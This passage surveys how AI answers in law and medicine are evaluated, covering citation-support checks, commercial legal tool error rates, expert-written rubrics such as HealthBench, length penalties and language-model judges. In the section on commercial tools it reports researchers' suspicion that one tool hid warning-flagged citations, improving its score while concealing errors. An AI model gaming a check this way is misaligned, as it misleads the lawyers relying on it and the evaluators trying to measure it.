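Legal citations need different checks depending on the kind of source. *CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from 1,000 questions about Chinese law, half from members of the public and half from the professional exam. For a statute, an entailment model estimates how strongly the article implies the sentence that cites it. For a precedent, another model first extracts the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision from both the case and the sentence that cites it. The entailment model then scores each part separately, so a case with similar facts but the opposite outcome should lose points on the decision.

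On 50 questions, the entailment model's scores agreed fairly well with human annotators' ratings (kappa = 0.69). The method is still a rough substitute for a lawyer's reading of a precedent. The facts of one case never imply the facts of another, so a lawyer asks whether the differences between the two cases matter.

A program also attaches the citations in this test, matching each statute it retrieves to the most similar sentence in the answer, even if the model wrote the answer without seeing any sources. On the public's questions, the answers Llama 3 wrote without sources still scored 67 out of 100 for statute support, compared with 87 when it had the statutes in its prompt. A citation can therefore score well even though the source had no influence on the answer. Agnoli and colleagues suspect this may happen in Google's Overviews.

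### Error rates of commercial legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 questions, producing the best-known figures on citation support in law. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key claim. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% of questions, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so on slightly more than 17%. These figures therefore combine wrong answers with correct answers that had unsupportive sources.

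Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85% of them. In one error, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case.

A low hallucination rate can also result from not answering. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or failed to cite sources on 62% of questions, and almost half of its remaining answers were hallucinated. The researchers noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool was hiding citations that carried a warning flag. Hiding them would improve its score on a check of whether citations are in force, but make the error harder to find.

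These results are now mainly of historical interest because they appear to cover older versions of the products, as beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. Such cases show that errors persist but not how common they are. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range, which suggests that nobody has published a direct replacement.

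The closest newer measurement is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested ChatGPT and three legal AI products on 200 questions of American law. To count as accurate, an answer had to be substantively correct with no incorrect elements. Vals scored citation support separately. Average accuracy was 79% to 81% for the AI products and 71% for lawyers. The market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the report cannot show whether Westlaw's and Lexis's tools have improved since 2024.

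### What a fully supported answer can lack

When a cited source supports a statement, a reader can find the basis for the statement there. This saves experts time. For example, a lawyer reviewing the trailer answer can go straight to section 8.2A-407 instead of searching for the rule on rent.

But an answer to the trailer question could have a support rate of 100% without telling the trucking company that it has to keep paying. The answer could say only that the manufacturer's warranty extends to the company and cite section 8.2A-209, which would be true and supported. If it added, without a source, that the company could stop paying, the support rate would still be 100% if it left out uncited statements. To detect the omission, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain.

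## Expert-written rubrics scored by a language model

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. An expert writes it once, and a language model then checks every answer against each criterion. This is easier for the model than grading from scratch because the expert has already made the professional judgments. For example, if the expert has decided that a patient needs an ambulance, the model only has to check whether the answer tells the patient to call one.

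### Adding up the points

The usual formula is:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a patient asks what to do after missing a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One criterion in HealthBench, which Agnoli and colleagues quote, deducts 8 points from an answer that recommends a double dose. An invented rubric for this question might combine that penalty with 7 points for saying to take the missed dose if it is still the same day, and 5 points for saying to tell the clinic that monitors the treatment. The maximum score would be 12, because penalties do not count towards it.

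| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both pieces of advice | 7 + 5 | 100% |
| Mentions only the clinic | 5 | 42% |
| Gives both, but says to take two doses if a day has passed | 7 + 5 − 8 | 33% |
| Says only to take a double dose | −8 | −67% |

The third answer could cause serious bleeding, yet it scores only about eight percentage points less than a harmless answer that says very little. The penalty lowers the score even less when the rubric is longer. If the positive criteria were worth 50 points in total, an otherwise perfect answer that recommended the double dose would score 84%.

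One solution is to fail any answer that contains a critical error, whatever else it gets right. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *GAPS*, a test of questions about lung cancer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, were more concerned about answers that collect easy points and miss the clinical substance. Their test has 2,500 cases from Chinese medical practice, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. An answer earns nothing for the first nine criteria it meets and an equal share of the marks for each one after that:

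coverage score = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

Credit toward the coverage score starts at ten criteria because physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.2. An answer that meets 15 criteria, or 50% of them, gets a coverage score of only 29%.

GPT-5.2, the best of eleven systems, met 52.1% of the criteria and had a coverage score of 32.9%. The coverage formula produces nearly all of this gap. If every one of GPT-5.2's answers had met the same number of criteria, its coverage score would still have been only 31.6%. Gaps of this size are therefore weak evidence for Zheng and colleagues' view that many answers pick up scattered points without covering the case. Comparing types of criteria gives better evidence for it. On average, the systems met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content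 of the particular case.

### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 5,000 medical conversations, most generated by language models, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. The median conversation has 11 criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and instruction following.

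OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians on the same answers and criteria. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on a random sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 among the physicians.

The replication confirms OpenAI's similar result, but it used the same grader and the same collection of physicians' verdicts, so it does not show how well GPT-4.1 grades other material. GPT-4.1's small lead over the physicians also does not mean it judges medicine better than they do, since a grader can gain such a lead by usually agreeing with the majority.

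The more serious limitation is that these comparisons cover only HealthBench's 34 reused criteria, and criteria written for a single conversation may be harder to apply. Zheng and colleagues tested graders on a more varied collection, in which about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. Two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other more senior doctors, separately graded 2,750 answers from eleven systems. Each group gave 82,500 yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how well three model graders matched these verdicts.

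| Grader | Macro-F1 with the mostly junior group | Macro-F1 with the senior group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extra training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772, so even the untrained graders came close to that level, which is encouraging for criteria written for one case. Agreement varied with the system that wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. The hardest answers to grade were often plausible ones that left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency.

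GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians. It judged that the answers met 36.9% of the criteria, while the physicians' figures were 51.0% and 54.3%. The published scores come from GPT-5.1, so they are probably well below what physicians would have given. Rankings changed less, and GPT-5.1 and the trained Qwen model agreed on four of the top five systems.

The trained grader's advantage may not carry over fully to new questions. Zheng and colleagues tested the grader on answers from systems it had not seen in training, but the training answers appear to come from the same 250 cases as the test answers. If so, the grader had already learned how physicians read many of these criteria.

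### HealthBench Professional and the length penalty

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, for comparing the best systems, because the company believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which score differences mean little. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' use of AI and has 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and changing the grader can change the scores even if the answers stay the same.

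OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a system can raise its score by writing more, even if the extra text makes the answer less useful to a busy clinician. On HealthBench Professional, the score of a 2,000-character answer (roughly 300 words) is not adjusted. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by 1,185 / 500 × 1.47 = 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, the deduction is 2.99 points per 500 characters, about twice as large.

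The scores below are from the same system card, including the Astra figures that OpenAI corrected on 22 September after finding a mistake in its test setup.

| System | HealthBench Professional, adjusted | Unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted | Unadjusted | Mean characters on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 1,760 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 1,764 |
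| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 62.4 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 59.8 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 1,930 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 |

The penalty doesn't change the order on HealthBench Professional, but it does on the original test, where Terra and GPT-5.5 have the highest unadjusted scores and Astra leads after the adjustment. The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI's o3 scored 60 on HealthBench in 2025 without any adjustment, which is higher than Astra's 56.9. It is more likely that newer systems get fewer points because they write shorter answers than that medical answers got worse.

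The penalty is a blunt correction because it lowers the score as much for a necessary warning as for padding. It also makes it easier to compare scores that should not be compared. LLM Reference, a website that tracks test results, cautions that OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards.

OpenAI's main argument for HealthBench Professional is that gains on it have predicted gains on the company's private tests. This evidence is useful, but outsiders cannot check it, and if the private tests also use rubrics, they may share some of the same weaknesses.

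### Law, finance and other professions

*PRBench* (2025) applies the method to law and finance, with more than 1,100 expert-written tasks and over 19,000 criteria, about 17 per task. It reports that models often reached their conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A rubric can detect this if it gives points for the reasoning as well as the conclusion. For the trailer question, it could give points for saying that the company must keep paying and separate points for showing that the contract is a finance lease.

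*ProfBench* (2025) covers finance, consulting, chemistry and physics, and 62.9% of its criteria concern reasoning. The best system at the time, GPT-5, scored 65.9%. *ProfBench* also tested more than 40 models as graders, and had to find ways to reduce their bias towards answers from particular companies. Breaking a grade into yes-or-no decisions therefore does not remove bias, because many criteria still leave room for judgement.

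The closest evidence on agreement with lawyers is Yu and colleagues' small test of DeCE, which also checks answers against criteria. Medicine has far more data on how consistently experts and models apply the same criterion.

### Defects in the rubrics themselves

Poor criteria can produce misleading scores even if a model applies each one exactly as its author would. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) looked for poor criteria in HealthBench Professional and two other medical tests. It used RIFT, an existing classification of eight defects, four in a single criterion and four in the rubric as a whole. The examples in the table were invented for the trailer question.

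| Defect | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Criterion | "Explains the law well" |
| Non-atomic (bundled) | Criterion | "Identifies the finance lease and explains the warranty" |
| Ungrounded | Criterion | "Cites the current statute", without saying which version is current |
| Misaligned or rigid | Criterion | "Names section 8.2A-407 in the first sentence" |
| Missing criteria | Rubric | Nothing about whether the company must keep paying |
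| Hackable | Rubric | A point for every section cited, so long lists score well |
| Low-signal | Rubric | Criteria so easy that good and poor answers score the same |
| Redundant | Rubric | Two criteria that both reward saying the rent is still due |

GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as bundled and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also flagged 97.7% of the rubrics as missing a criterion that the conversation called for.

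These rates depend heavily on which model does the checking. Five models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of criteria as bundled, between 1.6% and 41.9% of rubrics as hackable, and between 12.4% and 89.7% of rubrics as low-signal. When Dixit and Hosseini counted only defects that a majority of the five models flagged, the share of bundled criteria fell to 11.3%, but 55.9% of criteria were still misaligned or rigid and 89.1% of rubrics were still incomplete.

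The models also disagreed about which criteria were defective. For each type of defect, the average kappa between pairs of models was between 0.08 and 0.30. They agreed much more when they graded answers with the same criteria, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.88. Close agreement between graders is therefore no evidence that a rubric is sound.

No physician checked the flags, so nobody knows how many of the criteria are defective. With only about two criteria per conversation, most rubrics probably omit something, but a check that flags nearly all of them cannot help an evaluator decide which to fix. The models also missed obvious cases of bundling. In MentalHealthBench, a test of mental health conversations, many criteria contain the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", but the two models that checked them flagged only about 6% of these as bundled.

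### Splitting criteria and grading again

Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one defect, bundled criteria, changes scores. They replaced each bundled criterion with separate criteria that shared its points equally, then had the same model grade the same answers again.

Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, and it is then split into three criteria worth 2 points each. An answer that mentions one sign gets 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the original criterion instead requires all three signs, an answer that mentions two gets 0 points before the split and 4 after. Splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one" criteria and raise them on "all" criteria. If the grader only became stricter or more lenient between the two rounds, scores on both kinds would move in the same direction.

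As predicted, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores and splitting "all" criteria raised them. In conversations with an "at least one" criterion, scores fell by about 8 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 did. In conversations with "all" criteria, scores rose by 18.9 points. The effect on the whole test was smaller because many conversations have no bundled criteria. "At least one" splits lowered the overall score by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and "all" splits raised it by 2.7.

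Dixit and Hosseini then compared six systems using two common graders. Splitting every bundled criterion lowered the systems' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking under either grader. When the researchers added a seventh system, which had answered fewer of the conversations, two systems that were 0.3 points apart changed places under one grader. The ranking was stable because most of the systems' scores were far enough apart. If a hospital required a minimum score, splitting the criteria could still change its decision about a system near that score.

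On MentalHealthBench, splitting each "at least one" criterion into separate criteria mostly raised scores. More than half of the benchmark's "at least one" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. An answer that makes one of three listed mistakes receives the full penalty under the original rubric, but only a third of it after the split.

None of this establishes which version of a rubric is right. Dixit and Hosseini leave that to clinicians, but they advise rubric writers to split bundled requirements into separate items. This makes sense for "all" criteria, where partial credit is usually fair, but it is poor advice where the items are real alternatives. If an answer can deal with an emergency by telling the patient either to call an ambulance or to go straight to hospital, it should not have to say both. The legal experts who corrected DeCE's criteria loosened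 some of them for the same reason.

### Experts or models as authors

Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. Zheng and colleagues report that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. For 2,500 cases, that comes to roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours, which includes work on the cases and reference answers as well as the rubrics.

Chen, Sun and colleagues automated the work with a system that builds questions and rubrics from a clinical guideline:

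1. The system gathers the guideline and related evidence, then organises them as an outline and as a network of linked medical concepts.
2. It writes questions at four levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to making a decision where the evidence is incomplete.
3. For each question, an AI agent works out which patients, treatments, alternatives and outcomes are relevant, searches the evidence and writes a full answer.
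4. The agent turns the answer into criteria, with citations. Positive criteria describe what an answer must, should or could usefully contain, and negative ones describe errors, sorted by how much harm they could do.

Several model judges then score the answers. The published test uses an American guideline on lung cancer and has 92 questions with 1,691 criteria. The researchers report 90% agreement with clinicians' judgement and a kappa of 0.77.

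This approach makes criteria easy to trace to their sources, and an evaluator could rerun the system when the guideline changes. But the rubric can reward only what the guideline and related evidence contain. Expert judgement matters most where that evidence is lacking, and only seven of the 92 questions are of that kind. GPT-5's average score fell from 0.72 on factual questions to 0.45 on those seven, but seven questions are too few to measure the drop precisely. A model may also write criteria for the points that models usually make, so both the rubric and the answers could miss an unusual but important point.

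OpenAI turns physicians' feedback into rubrics, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The physicians review example answers, explain what is wrong with them and describe a better response. They have reviewed more than 700,000 answers. This helps the rubrics cover mistakes that AI systems actually make, which may be hard to imagine in advance. However, new systems may make different mistakes, which the rubrics would not cover until physicians had seen them.

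### Deciding in advance what makes an answer good

Any rubric defines a good answer before anyone has seen the answers. Critics can object that this rewards answers for matching the author's expectations. A correct point that the rubric does not list, such as the possibility of revoking acceptance in the trailer case, earns nothing. Such a point would lower the score in DeCE, but here it can do so only through a penalty for length.

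A rubric also misses false statements that its author did not foresee. Where a HealthBench rubric warned against a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, Agnoli and colleagues found that 22.2% of Google's AI Overviews made it, but rubric scores can't show how many other false claims the Overviews made.

Physicians' own answers give the objection some support. When physicians wrote answers for Zheng and colleagues, other physicians judged that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. Either the answers were poor or the rubrics required much more than doctors normally write. Both are plausible, since most of the physicians who wrote and graded the answers were residents and each case had 30 criteria. In HealthBench's early tests, unaided physicians also scored lower than AI systems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies.

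A comparison without a rubric can help separate these explanations. In OpenAI's June 2026 study, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel compared those answers with ones from AI systems. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians'. This suggests that rubrics are not the only reason AI systems outscore doctors. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI ran the study itself and physicians judging whole answers may prefer longer ones, as Bologna and colleagues suspected.

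The main reply to the objection is that fixed criteria make grading repeatable and open to inspection. A lawyer who disagrees with an overall mark of six out of ten may not be able to tell what the grader disliked. With a rubric, the lawyer can find the criterion where the answer lost points and argue that the answer met it or that it does not belong in the rubric. Zheng and colleagues make this easier by having their graders give a short reason for every verdict. Dixit and Hosseini could run their experiment only because the bundled criteria were written down, so they could find, rewrite and test them.

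The reply is convincing about consistency. Experts who grade without a rubric also have expectations, but these may change from one answer to the next, and nobody else can examine them. However, openness helps most with the criteria that are written down. If a rubric omits something important, the model will overlook it in every answer, and neither repeating the grading nor reading the verdicts will reveal the omission. Evaluators can look for such gaps by having experts grade some of the answers before seeing the rubric, then comparing the experts' reasons with the criteria.

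## Language models as overall judges of an answer

In the simplest form of overall judging, the evaluator gives a language model the question and the answer and asks how good the answer is. The model can credit a correct point that a rubric's author left out, but it has to make the professional judgements itself.

### Scores, choices, verdicts and panels

Most evaluators ask the judge model for a single score, such as 7 out of 10. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found this method in 42 of 49 healthcare studies. Single scores require few resources and can be compared with a pass mark, but some judge models give lower scores than others for the same answer.

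A judge can instead choose the better of two answers. Both people and models tend to be more consistent when comparing answers than when scoring them, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Scoring ten systems on 500 questions takes 5,000 judgements. Comparing all 45 pairs of those systems takes 22,500, or 45,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. A win also doesn't mean that the answer is right, since both answers might wrongly tell the trucking company to stop paying.

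When the evaluator has a reference solution, the judge can decide whether the answer agrees with it. The judge then has to compare two texts instead of recalling the law, but correct answers that the reference leaves out become a problem again.

A panel combines the judgments of several judges, and the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Suppose four judges give an answer 8, 7, 7 and 3. The mean is 6.25, the median is 7 and the lowest score is 3, so with a pass mark of 5 the answer passes on the mean or the median but fails on the lowest score. When judges give pass-or-fail verdicts, panels usually take a majority vote or require all the judges to agree.

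### When the judge lacks the expert's knowledge

A model judge may lack knowledge that a lawyer or physician would have. If an AI system answers the trailer question from a version of section 8.2A-407 that Virginia has since amended, a judge that was trained on the same outdated text will miss the error. The risk is greatest when the judge and the system come from the same company and share much of their training.

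Li, Akhtar and colleagues call this "shared ignorance" and argue that the usual agreement statistics cannot detect it. That is true of agreement between models, but agreement with experts can detect it if the experts know the point or look it up. It therefore matters how many experts a study used and how carefully they worked.

Szymanski and colleagues (2024) had dietitians and clinical psychologists choose between pairs of AI answers in their own fields. A model judge agreed with them 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Few evaluators still use models from that period, but newer ones can also fail where knowledge matters most. A review of 134 healthcare studies by Li and colleagues describes one in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for the original concepts and 0.24 for ones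 the researchers had altered. Kappa tends to fall when most items should get the same verdict, which may explain some of the drop.

A reference answer helps a model judge, but the judge still does not grade as an expert would. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from exam questions and had four language models answer in their own words. Medical experts and a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were given the official answers and decided which of the models' answers were correct. Of 743 answers, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270. Agreement between the experts and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.65. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.92, but this figure comes from only 15 shared items and excludes an expert who disagreed with the rest.

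A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The judge tended to check for overlap with the official answer and miss errors elsewhere, such as a mistake in advice the question had not asked for. Some answers used medical terms that do not exist, including hybrids of Polish and Latin. A physician notices these at once, but a check against the official answer can easily miss them.

### Pooled results from healthcare studies

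Li and colleagues collected the agreement figures from the studies in their review that reported them.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so the small gap between the first two medians understates how much agreement is due to chance. In one study that reported both measures, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

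The choice of standard can matter even more. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. If the review had used the second figure for this judge, its range for raw agreement would have started at 0.51.

Agreement also depends on the task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work, such as checking clinical documents, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Low agreement on reasoning can partly reflect disagreement among the experts themselves. On MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

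The medians probably make judges look better than they generally are. Only a minority of the 134 studies contributed to any row, and researchers have little reason to publish a system whose judge failed its check against experts. The checks are also often limited. In the smaller review, 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts, 21 used between one and four, and only five used 20 or more. Thirty-six did not test their judge for any kind of bias.

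Most of the figures are also for older models. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the larger review, and both reviews stopped collecting studies in early 2026.

### A test on physicians' real questions

The largest comparison with specialists is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026), which used 620 questions that American physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered the questions. The graders were 149 practising physicians, who received questions from their own specialties. They made 1,156 comparisons, each between two unlabelled answers, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

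OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points. Losses exceeded wins by about 2 points for both Claude and Gemini, and by 21 points for GPT-5.5.

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers. For each of the five measures, the researchers ranked the four systems by each model's choices and compared that ranking with the physicians' using Kendall's tau. They then averaged tau over the measures. Four systems form six pairs, so the five measures give 30 pairs of systems. If no systems tied, each average tau can be converted to the number of these pairs that the model put in the same order as the physicians.

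| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Panel of models | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the rest. The pair counts show little agreement beyond that. A judge that put OpenEvidence first on every measure would get 15 pairs right by that alone. The panel and GPT-5.5 got fewer than 15, so each must have put another system first at least once. If Claude and Gemini did put OpenEvidence first on every measure, Claude got only four of the other 15 pairs right and Gemini only seven, while a random order would get seven or eight on average.

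The judges did poorly, but the measurement is coarse. Reversing two neighbouring systems on one measure moves the average tau by 0.07, so the difference between the panel and GPT-5.5 equals two such reversals. The physicians' order was also uncertain in places. They rated Claude and Gemini about equally accurate in 45% of direct comparisons, so judges had no clear order to match for those two. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step on a five-step scale about three quarters of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the measures and only 0.09 on verifiability. GPT-5.5's last place was much clearer, at least among the physicians who saw the answers without citations.

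The judges could probably have done better, since they ran with "minimal" thinking and had only a short prompt, with no rubric or reference answer. The prompt also told them to reserve ties for answers they could not tell apart, which probably helped make their wins and losses more extreme than the physicians'. Feng and colleagues describe the judges as overconfident because of this difference.

OpenEvidence's role is another reason for caution. The company supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. The researchers have no affiliation with it, and they fixed their statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool also won, by smaller margins, among physicians without accounts and on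 a separate set of 187 HealthBench questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence in another 2026 study, which used 12 graders and questions from an institution's version of ChatGPT.

These concerns affect OpenEvidence's win more than the comparison between model judges and physicians, since the judges and physicians graded the same answers. But physicians who are used to OpenEvidence may like its style for reasons that don't apply to a model judge, which would lower agreement between the two.

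### Judging answers to incomplete questions

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026) tested a narrower judgement. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 HealthBench conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the shortened conversations. The same four models then judged whether each answer dealt properly with the gap, for example by asking for the missing details, or was confident, as if nothing were missing.

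Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the 200 answers. The stricter accepted 52% and the more lenient 70%. The four model judges accepted between 66% (Grok) and 84% (GPT-5.5), so all were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47, so the size of the judges' error depends heavily on which clinician was right.

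Adding judges did not help under the most permissive rule, but stricter rules did better against the stricter clinician.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Kappa with stricter clinician | Accepted, but clinician rejected | Rejected, but clinician accepted | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 accepts | 0.26 | 17 | 1 | 0.40 |
| At least two of four judges accept | 0.30 | 16 | 1 | 0.35 |
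| At least three accept | 0.39 | 12 | 3 | 0.33 |
| All four accept | 0.56 | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.3 accepts | 0.55 | 9 | 2 | 0.45 |

Grok alone did as well as the unanimous panel when compared with the stricter clinician, and slightly better when compared with the other. But with 50 answers, the confidence intervals are very wide, and the unanimous panel's runs from 0.27 to 0.79. The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges accepted.

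Some of the test questions were also flawed. The author, a physician, judged that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind these answers were still answerable after the cut, and that seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that didn't call for caution. Leaving out the unsuitable prompts made the judges look more lenient. The gap between their average acceptance rate and that of the human majority, which included the author's own grades, rose from 21 to 29 percentage points.

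### Law exams with a model solution

Language models have matched expert graders more closely on law exams. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each grade an answer, and the answer receives the lowest of their three scores. The models see the professor's model answer, and two legally trained researchers refined the grading instructions on a pilot sample.

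Three legal experts independently graded 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. In the alternative annotator test, the panel of language models beat each expert on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, and it passed without any allowance for being cheaper than an expert. The experts' marks differed by almost two points on average, so a more consistent judge could beat each of them.

Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, tested how much the supporting material contributes. They had 27 models grade German students' exam answers from 0 to 18, giving the models the examiner's model solution, a points scheme, both or neither. One panel used the median mark of three large open-weight models, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows agreement with the examiner in public law, measured by weighted kappa.

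| What the models received besides the case and the student's answer | GPT-5 alone | Best single member of the panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Model solution | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Points scheme | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The panel did much worse than its best member without the examiner's material, but with both the model solution and the points scheme it did better than any member and almost as well as GPT-5. The points scheme helped more than the model solution, even though it contains less law, probably because it shows how much each point is worth. Pooling helped most with three smaller models on a criminal-law case, where the best model reached 0.34 alone and taking the lowest of the three marks raised this to 0.49.

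GPT-5's kappa of 0.91 in public law equals the agreement between the examiner and human assistants who used the same points scheme. The figure comes from only 16 answers to a single case, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary. Despite the high kappa, GPT-5 tended to grade generously, marking about 60% of the answers too high and 10% too low. On the criminal-law case, which had 71 much longer answers, its kappa was 0.60 and its grade was within one point of the examiners' only 42% of the time.

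Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had GPT-5.4-mini grade solutions to German legal cases against a reference solution and a rubric with ten categories. On 45 solutions written by people, AI systems or people using AI, its grades had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with those of human reviewers, who had not seen who wrote each solution. Six judge models ranked the AI systems in a similar order. Two of them, from different companies, also passed the alternative annotator test on the solutions written by people. Each judge graded alone, so these results support using a judge with good reference material but are not evidence for pooling judges.

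### Why pooling helped in law but not in medicine

Pooling reduces only the errors that differ between judges. Suppose that each judge marks answers too high by b points on average and also makes errors with variance v. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the expected squared error of the average of n judges is:

squared error = b² + v × (r + (1 − r) / n)

If b is 1, v is 4 and r is 0.5, one judge has an expected squared error of 5. Using four judges reduces it to 3.5, but adding more cannot bring it below 3. Adding judges does not reduce shared leniency or correct mistakes that all the judges make because none of them knows the relevant point.

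The missing-information judges had this problem. In almost all of their disagreements with the stricter clinician, they accepted an answer that the clinician rejected. A vote among lenient judges is still lenient, so the panel needed a stricter rule. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Fan and colleagues' lowest-score rule is the same as requiring every judge to pass an answer, which was also the best panel rule when compared against the stricter clinician. The findings from law and medicine therefore conflict less than they seem to. However, taking the lowest score is a crude way to correct leniency, and it would make a panel of strict judges worse. Where expert grades are available, an evaluator can use them to estimate the judges' bias and correct for it directly.

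The material the judges received probably matters more than the rule. The law-exam judges had model solutions or points schemes, while the physicians' questions came with neither. This is the best-supported explanation, because Al Zubaer and colleagues changed only the material and kept the models and the students' answers the same. A judge with the examiner's solution doesn't have to supply all the law itself, so its remaining errors are more likely to be differences in how it awards points, which averaging can reduce.

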